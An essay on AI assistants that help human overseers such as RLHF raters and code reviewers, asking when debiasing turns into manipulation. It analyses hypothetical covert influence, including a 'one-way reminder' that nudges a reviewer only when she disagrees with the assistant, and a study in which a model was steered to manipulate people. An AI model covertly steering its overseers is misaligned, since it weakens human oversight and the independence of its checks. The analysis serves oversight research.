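# Can AI assistants debias their human overseers without manipulating them?

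## Human overseers, their biases and the assistants meant to help them

An overseer is someone whose judgment determines whether an organisation accepts, rewards or stops an AI system's output or action. Overseers choose the better of two chatbot answers, approve or reject code that an AI system has written, investigate actions that a monitoring program has flagged, and sign off on automated decisions about bail or hiring. They make mistakes, and some of their mistakes repeatedly lean in the same direction. Psychologists call such a tendency a bias, and any intervention meant to reduce it debiasing. An AI assistant could help debias an overseer by showing her what she missed or why she tends to miss it. But an assistant that can correct her verdict can also push it toward the one its maker prefers.

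### Who the overseers are and why their errors matter

Raters have the most direct influence on how a model behaves. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer raters will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

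Many software companies require a reviewer other than the author to read each code change before it goes into the product, and the author is now often an AI agent. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the rarer job of auditor. Automated filters monitor an AI system that might be working against its operators, and a human auditor confirms any alarm before anyone takes a costly step. Nearly everything the auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare case that is not.

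Human overseers also include the officials who approve automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The law relies heavily on these people, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight. But they are not always an effective check. In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people who could edit an algorithm's scores relied on a biased algorithm much as they did on one with unsystematic errors.

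When a rater errs, the error can end up inside the model. Random mistakes do limited damage there, because neural networks tolerate a good deal of random noise in their training labels. A shared lean is different, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains: it adds an error with a direction, and ordinary training does not remove it. The arithmetic is short. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the probability p that raters prefer answer A to answer B fixes the gap between the two rewards:

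r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the answers are equally good and the raters are unbiased, p is 0.50 and the gap is zero. If a shared bias raises p to 0.53, as in the example in *Rater State Bias*, the gap becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, which looks too small to matter.

Training can amplify a small bias among raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to an idealized version of RLHF, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)) and then rescales. Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. For illustration, take β = 10 and two answers that the model used to give equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.12. After training, the favored answer is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely as the other, so it makes up 77% of the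 pair. A lean of three percentage points among raters has become a lean of 27 in the model. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing a user's false belief. Under light training pressure, sycophancy grows if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average, and raters who like agreement can produce that gap. Such gaps were common in the paper's experiments.

### Judging a system more capable than the judge

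Even a careful, unbiased rater often cannot tell which answer is better. For example, a model may write code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behavior in AI systems when people cannot judge that behavior efficiently. Proposed solutions try to break a hard judgment into easier ones that people can get right. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. A simpler scheme gives the rater an assistant. An overseer-facing assistant is any AI system that helps an overseer judge, whether or not it is also the system being judged.

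The worry that human bias would limit such schemes goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell argued that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so developers will have to learn them by asking people many questions, and their answers will reflect their biases. They suggested aiming instead for the answers people would give if they had all the knowledge and time they needed and someone had pointed out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. On that definition, debiasing is part of alignment rather than a refinement to add later.

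Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever tendencies a judge already has. If a judge drops a bias when a debater exposes it, she will reach better verdicts than she could alone. But if she likes to hear her bias confirmed, she will reward the debater who panders to it, and training on her verdicts will produce debaters skilled at pandering. There might be a threshold of ability between these two cases. They offered this as an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold most people fall on.

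One of their informal trials failed because the judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in computational complexity theory, and the judge believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout. An honest helper therefore needs some idea of what the judge is thinking, which would also be useful to a dishonest one.

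AISI has since taken up the concern under the heading "systematic human error". In its setting, raters judge a strong model's outputs with the help of AI assistants, and both the raters and the assistants know less than the model. Someone could in principle establish the outputs' true quality, even if the raters cannot see it. Among other things, AISI wants to know whether raters rely on the assistants more or less than the assistants' accuracy justifies.

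### A code reviewer and her assistant

Suppose a reviewer at a software company must approve or reject a change to the billing service that lets customers claim partial refunds. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs largely by itself, wrote the change, and it passes the automatic tests. The reviewer also has an assistant, a language model that has processed the change, summarizes it, comments on particular lines and answers questions. She doesn't know that the code computes the wrong balance whenever a customer claims two partial refunds on the same invoice.

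The human overseer is probably in a hurry. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI accounted for about 90% of code changes. The volume of changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. Substantive human review fell from 39% of changes to 21%, approvals without comment doubled, and automated review came to cover more changes than human review. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not collapse, but that measure can miss defects that surface slowly or that nobody traces to the change that caused them.

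Other developers report similar habits. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of the 116 developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and the rest skim it or run it immediately. Part of the trouble is that the code looks good. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says, "Polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

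### Four biases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with new AI tools, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a strict measure of it from earlier reviewers of the field, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then sees a wrong machine output and switches to it.

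*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used a looser test but came close to the reviewer's situation. Its 36 participants, all with at least basic Python, worked with a coding agent that wrote each function for them. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. They readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. Lack of skill explains some of this, not just deference to the agent, since self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

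Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. In oversight, people may have gotten that belief from the AI they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people long answers from the language model GPT-4, told them it was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. After their research, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias predicts this, but a layperson might also fail to find or understand the page that refutes a technical claim.

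Anchoring, a concept from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, means relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) applies it to people who evaluate AI output. For example, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs with planted flaws, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who started from the AI review kept 89% of its points on average and looked mostly at the lines it mentioned, while developers working alone varied widely in where they looked. The AI review helped them find more minor flaws but did not increase the number of serious flaws they found, and it saved no time. If the billing assistant opens with a remark about a badly named variable, the reviewer may pay less attention to the refund calculation further down than they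 would have without an assistant.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it in *The bias blind spot* (2002). Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues found it again in preregistered experiments with 969 people, reported in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021). A code reviewer shows this bias if she agrees that her colleagues approve tidy-looking code too easily but is sure that she doesn't.

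Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a scale to measure people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. People read descriptions of 14 biases and rate how far each applies to themselves and to the average American, and the average difference is their score. The scores were unrelated to intelligence or general decision-making skill. Rea (2015), in *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot*, reports that only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than average. The usual explanation is that people judge others by their behavior and themselves by introspection. For example, a doctor who has accepted gifts from a drug company can't recall a gift ever changing a prescription, so she concludes that none did. She can't search her colleagues' thoughts in the same way, so she suspects them.

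In experiments reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), an accurate algorithm made people more accurate and a biased one made them more biased, by equal amounts. But the participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

### Ways of debiasing, and a difficulty

Debiasing methods train the person, help her at the moment of decision, or change how the choice is presented to her. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), who studied training by games and videos, recommend using it alongside better incentives, better presentation of information and nudges. For training, the code reviewer might take a course with practice on planted defects, weeks before she sees the billing change. For help at the moment of decision, she might see an argument for rejecting the change beside the argument for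 approving it. Changing the presentation might mean hiding the assistant's verdict until she has recorded her own, or attaching an estimate of how uncertain that verdict is. An AI assistant's help is hard to separate from presentation, because any help it gives must appear on her screen in some order and wording.

Suppose the assistant comments that the refund code gives the wrong balance after two partial refunds on one invoice. The reviewer can run that case to check. If the assistant instead comments that she is about to approve the change because it looks tidy, she has no comparable test, because she will find no trace of the bias by looking inward, whether or not it is there. She may dismiss the comment. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a large bias blind spot give less weight to advice and gain less from debiasing. Or she may accept the comment because the assistant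 is usually right, which is also how automation bias works.

An overseer's confidence does not reliably show whether her judgment is right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect. Mean confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. At least for errors of this kind, these results count against giving more weight to more confident ratings, an idea AISI raises.

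People's ratings of their own checking were somewhat informative, however. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Time spent was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. An assistant with access to such timings would have evidence about the reviewer that she may lack herself, so she has good reason to listen when it warns that she is rushing. But without that evidence, she would have trouble noticing if the warnings were false, or if they came only on changes that the assistant's maker wanted her to reject. Whether that sort of influence is manipulation depends on how the word is defined.

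## When influence on a judge counts as manipulation

Manipulation, roughly, is influence that works by getting around a person's reasoning or weakening it. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. They have no agreed definition beyond that, and the rival accounts give different answers about the same piece of help. Consider four things that the billing reviewer's assistant might do:

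- **Teaching.** Weeks before the refund change arrives, the assistant gives her practice reviews with planted defects. After each one, it shows her what she missed and explains that reviewers tend to approve tidy code too fast.
- **Reminder.** Before she records any verdict, a message repeats the point about tidy code and suggests running an unusual case.
- **Silent reordering.** The assistant's comments would have opened with the badly named variable, which might anchor her. The assistant moves the refund calculation to the top and doesn't tell her.
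- **One-way reminder.** She sees the message about tidy code only when her draft verdict differs from the assistant's recommendation. She doesn't know about this condition.

### Rival accounts

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide, but hiddenness is the essential part. Suppose your friends know that you want to drink less, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you skip the drinks. On this account, your friends have manipulated you even if you are glad you didn't drink.

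The teaching and the ordinary reminder happen in the open, so they aren't manipulation. The silent reordering is hidden, so it meets the definition, although Susser and colleagues are less critical of nudges that correct a weakness instead of exploiting it. The one-way reminder is harder to classify, because the reviewer can see the message. Susser and colleagues argue that people depend on reliable assumptions about why an influence is there. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a packet assumes that health officials want fewer people to smoke. If the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to put it there, the influence would be hidden even though the smoker could see the picture. The reviewer likewise assumes that she gets a reminder because she is at risk of a mistake, when she actually gets it because she disagrees with the assistant.

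The usual objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is obvious. A guilt trip can work on someone who knows exactly what is going on, which is why Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness only as a good proxy for manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knowingly gives in has either been coerced or acted on a bad reason, and in both cases she still makes the decision herself. On this view, an assistant that openly kept asking a reviewer "are you sure?" until she gave up would not be manipulating her. Others would disagree, because they count pressure short of coercion as manipulation.

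A second family of accounts starts from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If "bypass" means what subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing counts as manipulation, not even guilt trips or peer pressure. If it means any non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts. More recent versions therefore focus on how the influence affects the person's thinking. Jason Hanna defines manipulation, or at least some types of it, as intentionally using non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo describes it as deliberately interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons.

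On these versions, the silent reordering is fine because moving the refund calculation up improves the reviewer's deliberation, even though a comment's position in a list is no reason to believe anything. The one-way reminder makes her think again, which looks harmless on any single occasion but does damage over a hundred reviews. She rechecks only the verdicts that differ from the assistant's, so how carefully she checks depends on the assistant's opinion rather than the evidence.

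In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state", such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or attention out of proportion to what matters. In his earlier paper *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, he applies this to prompts that make a fact stand out, which he counts as manipulative only if they make the fact more prominent than its importance for the decision warrants. By that test, the silent reordering is acceptable, because the refund calculation deserves more attention than a variable name. The teaching passes only if the feedback is accurate, since exaggerating how often the reviewer errs would give her a false belief about her own judgment, as gaslighting does. The one-way reminder gives her too much doubt about the verdicts that go against the assistant and perhaps too little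 about the rest.

Noggle has since widened the account to cover pressure. He now defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgment as one kind of mistake. The reviewer would make that mistake if she gave in to the pestering assistant. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works this way.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standard makes a mental state faulty. Some use the influencer's own standard, so that people manipulate only when they offer reasons they themselves consider bad. Noggle points out that this standard is awkward to apply when dozens of people produce a single campaign advertisement. It is at least as awkward for a language model, whose behavior comes from its training data, its raters and its maker's instructions. The political theorist Keith Dowding gives conditions that rule out manipulation instead of defining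 it. The persuader must offer the reasons that convinced him, and must want to reach the truth together with the other person. The one-way reminder violates the first condition because it gives tidy code as the reason to think again, although disagreement triggered it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted terms that would fit a machine whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They describe influence along four axes:

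- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram of the training setup, a path runs from the system's action, through the person's state, to the reward. RLHF creates such a path, since the reward depends on what raters approve.
- **Intent.** A system has intent if its behavior makes sense as the product of planning toward some objective. This involves no claim about a mind. Suppose that the one-way reminders stopped working and the assistant found another way to win agreement. That would be evidence of intent.
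- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her beliefs, preferences or behavior.
- **Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine the axes into a definition, though they think covertness is probably necessary. Franklin and colleagues quote an earlier definition from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system manipulates if it acts as though pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. That definition doesn't require harm, so the silent reordering would count as manipulation if training had rewarded the assistant for changing verdicts, even verdicts that deserved changing. It would not count if the definition also required harm.

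| | Hidden influence | Worse reasoning | Faulty mental state | Four axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teaching** | No | No | No, if the feedback is accurate | Low covertness, little harm |
| **Reminder** | No | No | No, if it is in proportion | Low covertness, little harm |
| **Silent reordering** | Yes | No | No | High covertness, little harm |
| **One-way reminder** | Yes, until she learns the condition | Yes, over many cases | Yes, if her doubts become lopsided | High covertness, harm if it overturns correct verdicts |

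The accounts differ on the silent reordering, which is the kind of help a well-meaning designer would be most tempted to build. They differ less on the one-way reminder, but they imply different remedies for it. If the maker told the reviewer about the condition, the influence would no longer be hidden, but Noggle could still object if the reviewer's doubts stayed lopsided. Whether they would depends on how people respond to disclosure.

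A designer may not need to choose among accounts of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. A critic of an overseer's assistant would then make a specific complaint, such as that it conceals why a message appears or that it casts doubt in only one direction.

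### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest direct test so far is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It defines "persuasion" as any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behavior, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people room to reflect. Manipulation deliberately gets around or degrades people's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

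They also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes. Article 5, for example, prohibits subliminal techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A hidden influence that helped a code reviewer would seem to fall outside that ban, even if philosophers called it manipulation.

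The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favored one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information.

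Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to an invented campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial.

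Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model was not told to use these tactics.

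The explicitly steered model used cues at more than three times the rate of the non-explicitly steered model, but it was not significantly more successful on policy. Both models changed beliefs and won petition commitments more often than the cards did. In finance, both again beat the cards on most measures, and explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering only at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned toward. In health, the explicitly steered model changed more people's minds than either alternative, while the non-explicitly steered model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

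Individual cues gave mixed results too. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and the model might have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

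The studies compared the model with one-sided reading, so they cannot show how far it moved people relative to balanced information. They also cannot show how much of the movement was due to manipulation. Good arguments change minds too, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy." The studies do establish that developers cannot infer an assistant's effect from the number of suspicious phrases it uses. A search for these eight cues would probably also miss both the silent reordering, which adds no words, and a politely worded one-way reminder.

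### Nudges and boosts

The silent reordering is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is another example. So is telling a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die, which seems to make patients more likely to choose the operation.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not justify every deliberate use of it. Defenders of nudges point out that every choice has to be presented somehow. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and an assistant's comments have to come in some order, so it seems odd to object when someone picks the order that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people,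 but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves open which deliberate uses are acceptable.

Noggle's test of proportion requires the order of the comments to match their importance for the decision. In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles accepts that nudges sometimes manipulate, but argues that institutions may use them for legitimate goals because people can easily resist them. That defense is weaker for a hurried reviewer who doesn't know that anyone chose the order.

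*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) argues that a nudge can depend on a person's good reasoning and still exploit it. The one-way reminder does this, since it most affects conscientious reviewers, who are the ones who recheck their verdicts when a message suggests it.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with "boosts", which build a skill that people can use as they like. Teaching doctors to turn percentages into counts of patients is a standard example. A boost needs the learner's cooperation, so it is hard to give secretly, and she can apply the skill to problems its designer never considered. In the reviewer's case, the teaching is a boost, while the ordinary reminder is closer to a nudge unless she learns to ask herself the question without it.

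Boosts are therefore easier to defend, but someone still chooses the curriculum. If every practice case showed a bad change the reviewer had approved, and none showed a good change she had rejected, she might learn to be suspicious of everything. Each lesson would be accurate and open, but the course would still push her toward rejecting changes.

### Improving someone's beliefs unasked

Suppose the silent reordering does make the reviewer more accurate, but she never asked for it and the assistant's maker never consulted her. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this sort of interference epistemic paternalism and argued that it is sometimes justified. His main example was the courtroom, where judges keep certain evidence from jurors because the jurors would probably give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later defended the practice, arguing that people are both biased and overconfident,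 so they will often decline help that would correct them. The bias blind spot makes this argument stronger for overseers, since those who most need a correction may be the least willing to accept one.

One reply is that manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them. Many philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it, and that an open method is better if one is available. An open method is usually available in the reviewer's case, since the assistant could say that it put the refund calculation first and explain why. Another reply, given in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), is that manipulation replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, even though the people affected probably know most about their own lives.

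That second reply fits overseers poorly. A company that has the reviewer check an AI system's work wants a judgment that the system did not produce. If an assistant quietly steers her, her approval is less useful as a check, even when it steers her to the right conclusion. This is true even though she is deciding for the company's customers and the assistant may know more about the code than she does.

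Others doubt that manipulation always takes away autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and denies that an autonomous person would always reject manipulation. She considers it a common and often benign part of human relationships, including romantic love.

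Prior consent would remove some of the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, as when someone asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. The reviewer could agree in advance to let the assistant rearrange its comments to offset first impressions. She would then know that it does this, but not when. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a general answer to how much a person must know about an influence before it stops being covert.

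Consent has to cover what the assistant actually does. Franklin and colleagues say that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. A reviewer who agreed to "reminders that reduce bias" would not have agreed to reminders that appear only when she disagrees. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act exempted subliminal techniques from its ban only if they were used for approved therapeutic purposes and with the person's specific informed consent.

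The reviewer's full consent settles whether the assistant wrongs her, but it doesn't make the corrections right, and the customers who depend on her verdict have not consented. It is also not enough to ask her afterward whether she approves of how she has changed, a check that Carroll and colleagues suggest for recommender systems, because an influence that made her trust the assistant too much would also make her more likely to approve.

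### Who decides what counts as a bias

Debiasing a judge assumes that someone can tell a bias from a sensible habit. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers are too quick to see biases. Rules of thumb that ignore information can be as accurate as elaborate calculation, or more accurate, in the environments where people use them. Some apparent errors also shrink when the problem is presented in a more natural form. For example, doctors who misjudge what a positive test means often do much better when they are given counts of patients instead of percentages. Kahneman and Tversky replied that such changes make some errors less common but don't eliminate them.

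On Gigerenzer's view, whether the reviewer's trust in tidy code is a bias depends on how well tidiness predicts quality in the code she reviews. When people wrote all of it, tidiness may have been a fair sign of care, and approving tidy changes faster would have been a good use of her time. A coding agent can produce tidy code whether or not the logic is right, so the same habit may now mislead her. An assistant that calls the habit a bias should have evidence from her own company, such as how often tidy changes later prove defective.

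This dispute also affects definitions of manipulation, because those that appeal to worse reasoning or faulty mental states need a standard of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several candidates, including objective, subjective and ecological standards. If the assistant's maker sets the standard, it can call any disagreement with the assistant a bias and any pressure to agree debiasing.

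The reviewer of the refund code can at least run the program and see whether the balance is right, but many raters have no such test. Suppose a rater is comparing two accurate answers to a person who has just lost a job, and she prefers the gentle one to the blunt one. An assistant could point out a fact she overlooked, but if it called her preference a bias, it would be replacing her taste with its maker's.

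Carroll and colleagues expect similar trouble with any attempt to sort harmful changes in belief or preference from harmless ones. One proposal is to compare how people change with how they would have changed without the AI system. But they might have become more polarized without it, and it isn't obvious that this should be the baseline. Another proposal is to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that chooses exercises to help students learn mathematics.

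An assistant could still tell the rater that she preferred the blunt answer in a similar case yesterday. That holds her to a standard she set herself, although she may have changed her mind for a good reason.

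## Telling better judgment from a moved verdict

An assistant that alters a reviewer's verdicts may have made her better at telling flawed changes from sound ones, or only more suspicious of everything. If the right answers can be established, signal detection theory offers a way to tell which has happened. The theory grew out of Gustav Fechner's idea, published in 1860, that the same weight feels heavier on one occasion than on another because of random variation in the nervous system. In the early 1950s, psychologists and statisticians developed it into a general method for studying yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

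### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose each code change makes the billing reviewer suspicious to some degree. Flawed changes make her more suspicious on average, but some sound changes look worse to her than some flawed ones. She flags a change when her suspicion passes a certain level. Flagging a flawed change is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Flagging a sound change is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection. Her hit rate is the share of flawed changes she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she flags.

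In the simplest version of the theory, her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound changes and one for flawed ones. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how far her cutoff lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that she needs more suspicion than the midpoint before she flags a change. Nobody can observe the curves, but both quantities follow from the two rates:

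d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half the area under the curve lies to the left of the peak, and z(0.10) is −1.28 because a tenth lies more than 1.28 standard deviations to the left of it.

In an invented case, the reviewer checks 100 changes, 20 of them flawed. On her own, she flags 10 of the flawed changes and 8 of the sound ones, so her hit rate is 0.50 and her false-alarm rate is 0.10. Her d′ is therefore 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and her c is 0.64. Her company then tries two interventions on similar batches.

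| | Flawed changes flagged (of 20) | Sound changes flagged (of 80) | Right verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 10 | 8 | 82 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| **After intervention A** | 14 | 18 | 76 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| **After intervention B** | 14 | 8 | 86 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

She catches four more flaws after either intervention, but only intervention B has made her better at telling what is flawed from what isn't. Intervention A has just made her more willing to flag anything, so she also raises ten more false alarms. A company that counted only caught flaws would rate the two interventions equally.

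The number of right verdicts is not a safe substitute for d′. The reviewer would get 80 right by approving everything, which beats her 76 after intervention A, but she would catch no flaws. The problem also arises when both kinds of case are equally common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. Two people both have a d′ of 2.0, but one gets 84% right and the other 74%, because the second is more willing to call a face old.

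A lower threshold can still be the right choice. Intervention A produces four extra catches and ten extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed flaw is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for software that handles customers' refunds. But the company should make that tradeoff openly, rather than have the threshold lowered as a side effect of something called debiasing or because the assistant's maker prefers it.

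A higher d′ also doesn't show that the help was even-handed. The company would see the same figures for intervention B if the assistant corrected some of her wrongful approvals but none of her wrongful rejections.

With only 20 flawed changes in each batch, the 0.53 gain in d′ after intervention B has a standard error of about 0.49, so it could easily be luck. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so researchers usually treat 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5. If c drops, the reviewer may have decided to flag changes on weaker grounds, or every change may now look worse to her.

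### Games that teach people to spot false news

Research on false news shows how easily a moved threshold can be mistaken for better judgment. *Bad News* is a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed it on the idea that a weakened dose of misinformation, like a vaccine, should help people resist the real thing. Players act as a fake-news producer and win followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. A shorter related game, *Go Viral!*, covers COVID-19 and has the support of the World Health Organization.

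The designers and their colleagues tested the games by asking people to rate news items before and after playing. People believed the false items less afterward, and the researchers took this as a sign that the games worked. Some of their papers left ratings of true items out of the main analysis or didn't report them.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five of these studies with signal detection methods. They could treat every point on the participants' seven-point rating scale as a possible cutoff and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. The area under the curve measures discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. Unlike d′, it doesn't require two bell curves of equal width. A separate index measured participants' leaning, from −1 for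 calling everything true to +1 for calling everything false.

One of the reanalyzed experiments had 96 people play *Bad News*. Their discrimination did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75), but their leaning shifted toward calling items false, from 0.07 to 0.24. Across the five studies, the games made people more likely to call any news item false, and did not improve discrimination when the true and false items were comparable.

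The condition about comparable items matters because discrimination did rise in some of the data. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the researchers had invented the false items and taken the true ones from major news events, which many players would have known to be true, so extra suspicion could do little to change their ratings of the true items. Discrimination also rose in a test of *Go Viral!*, from 0.86 to 0.89, but it rose from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who played Tetris instead.

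Later tests mostly agreed with the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) describe four parallel replications by teams of psychology undergraduates, with a total of 353 participants. Each participant rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. The game reduced belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true ones by 0.51, but players did not get better at telling them apart. Belief fell more for tweets that people had initially judged true than for those they were unsure about, even among tweets that really were true. The experiments had only about an even chance of detecting an effect confined to false tweets, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the game.

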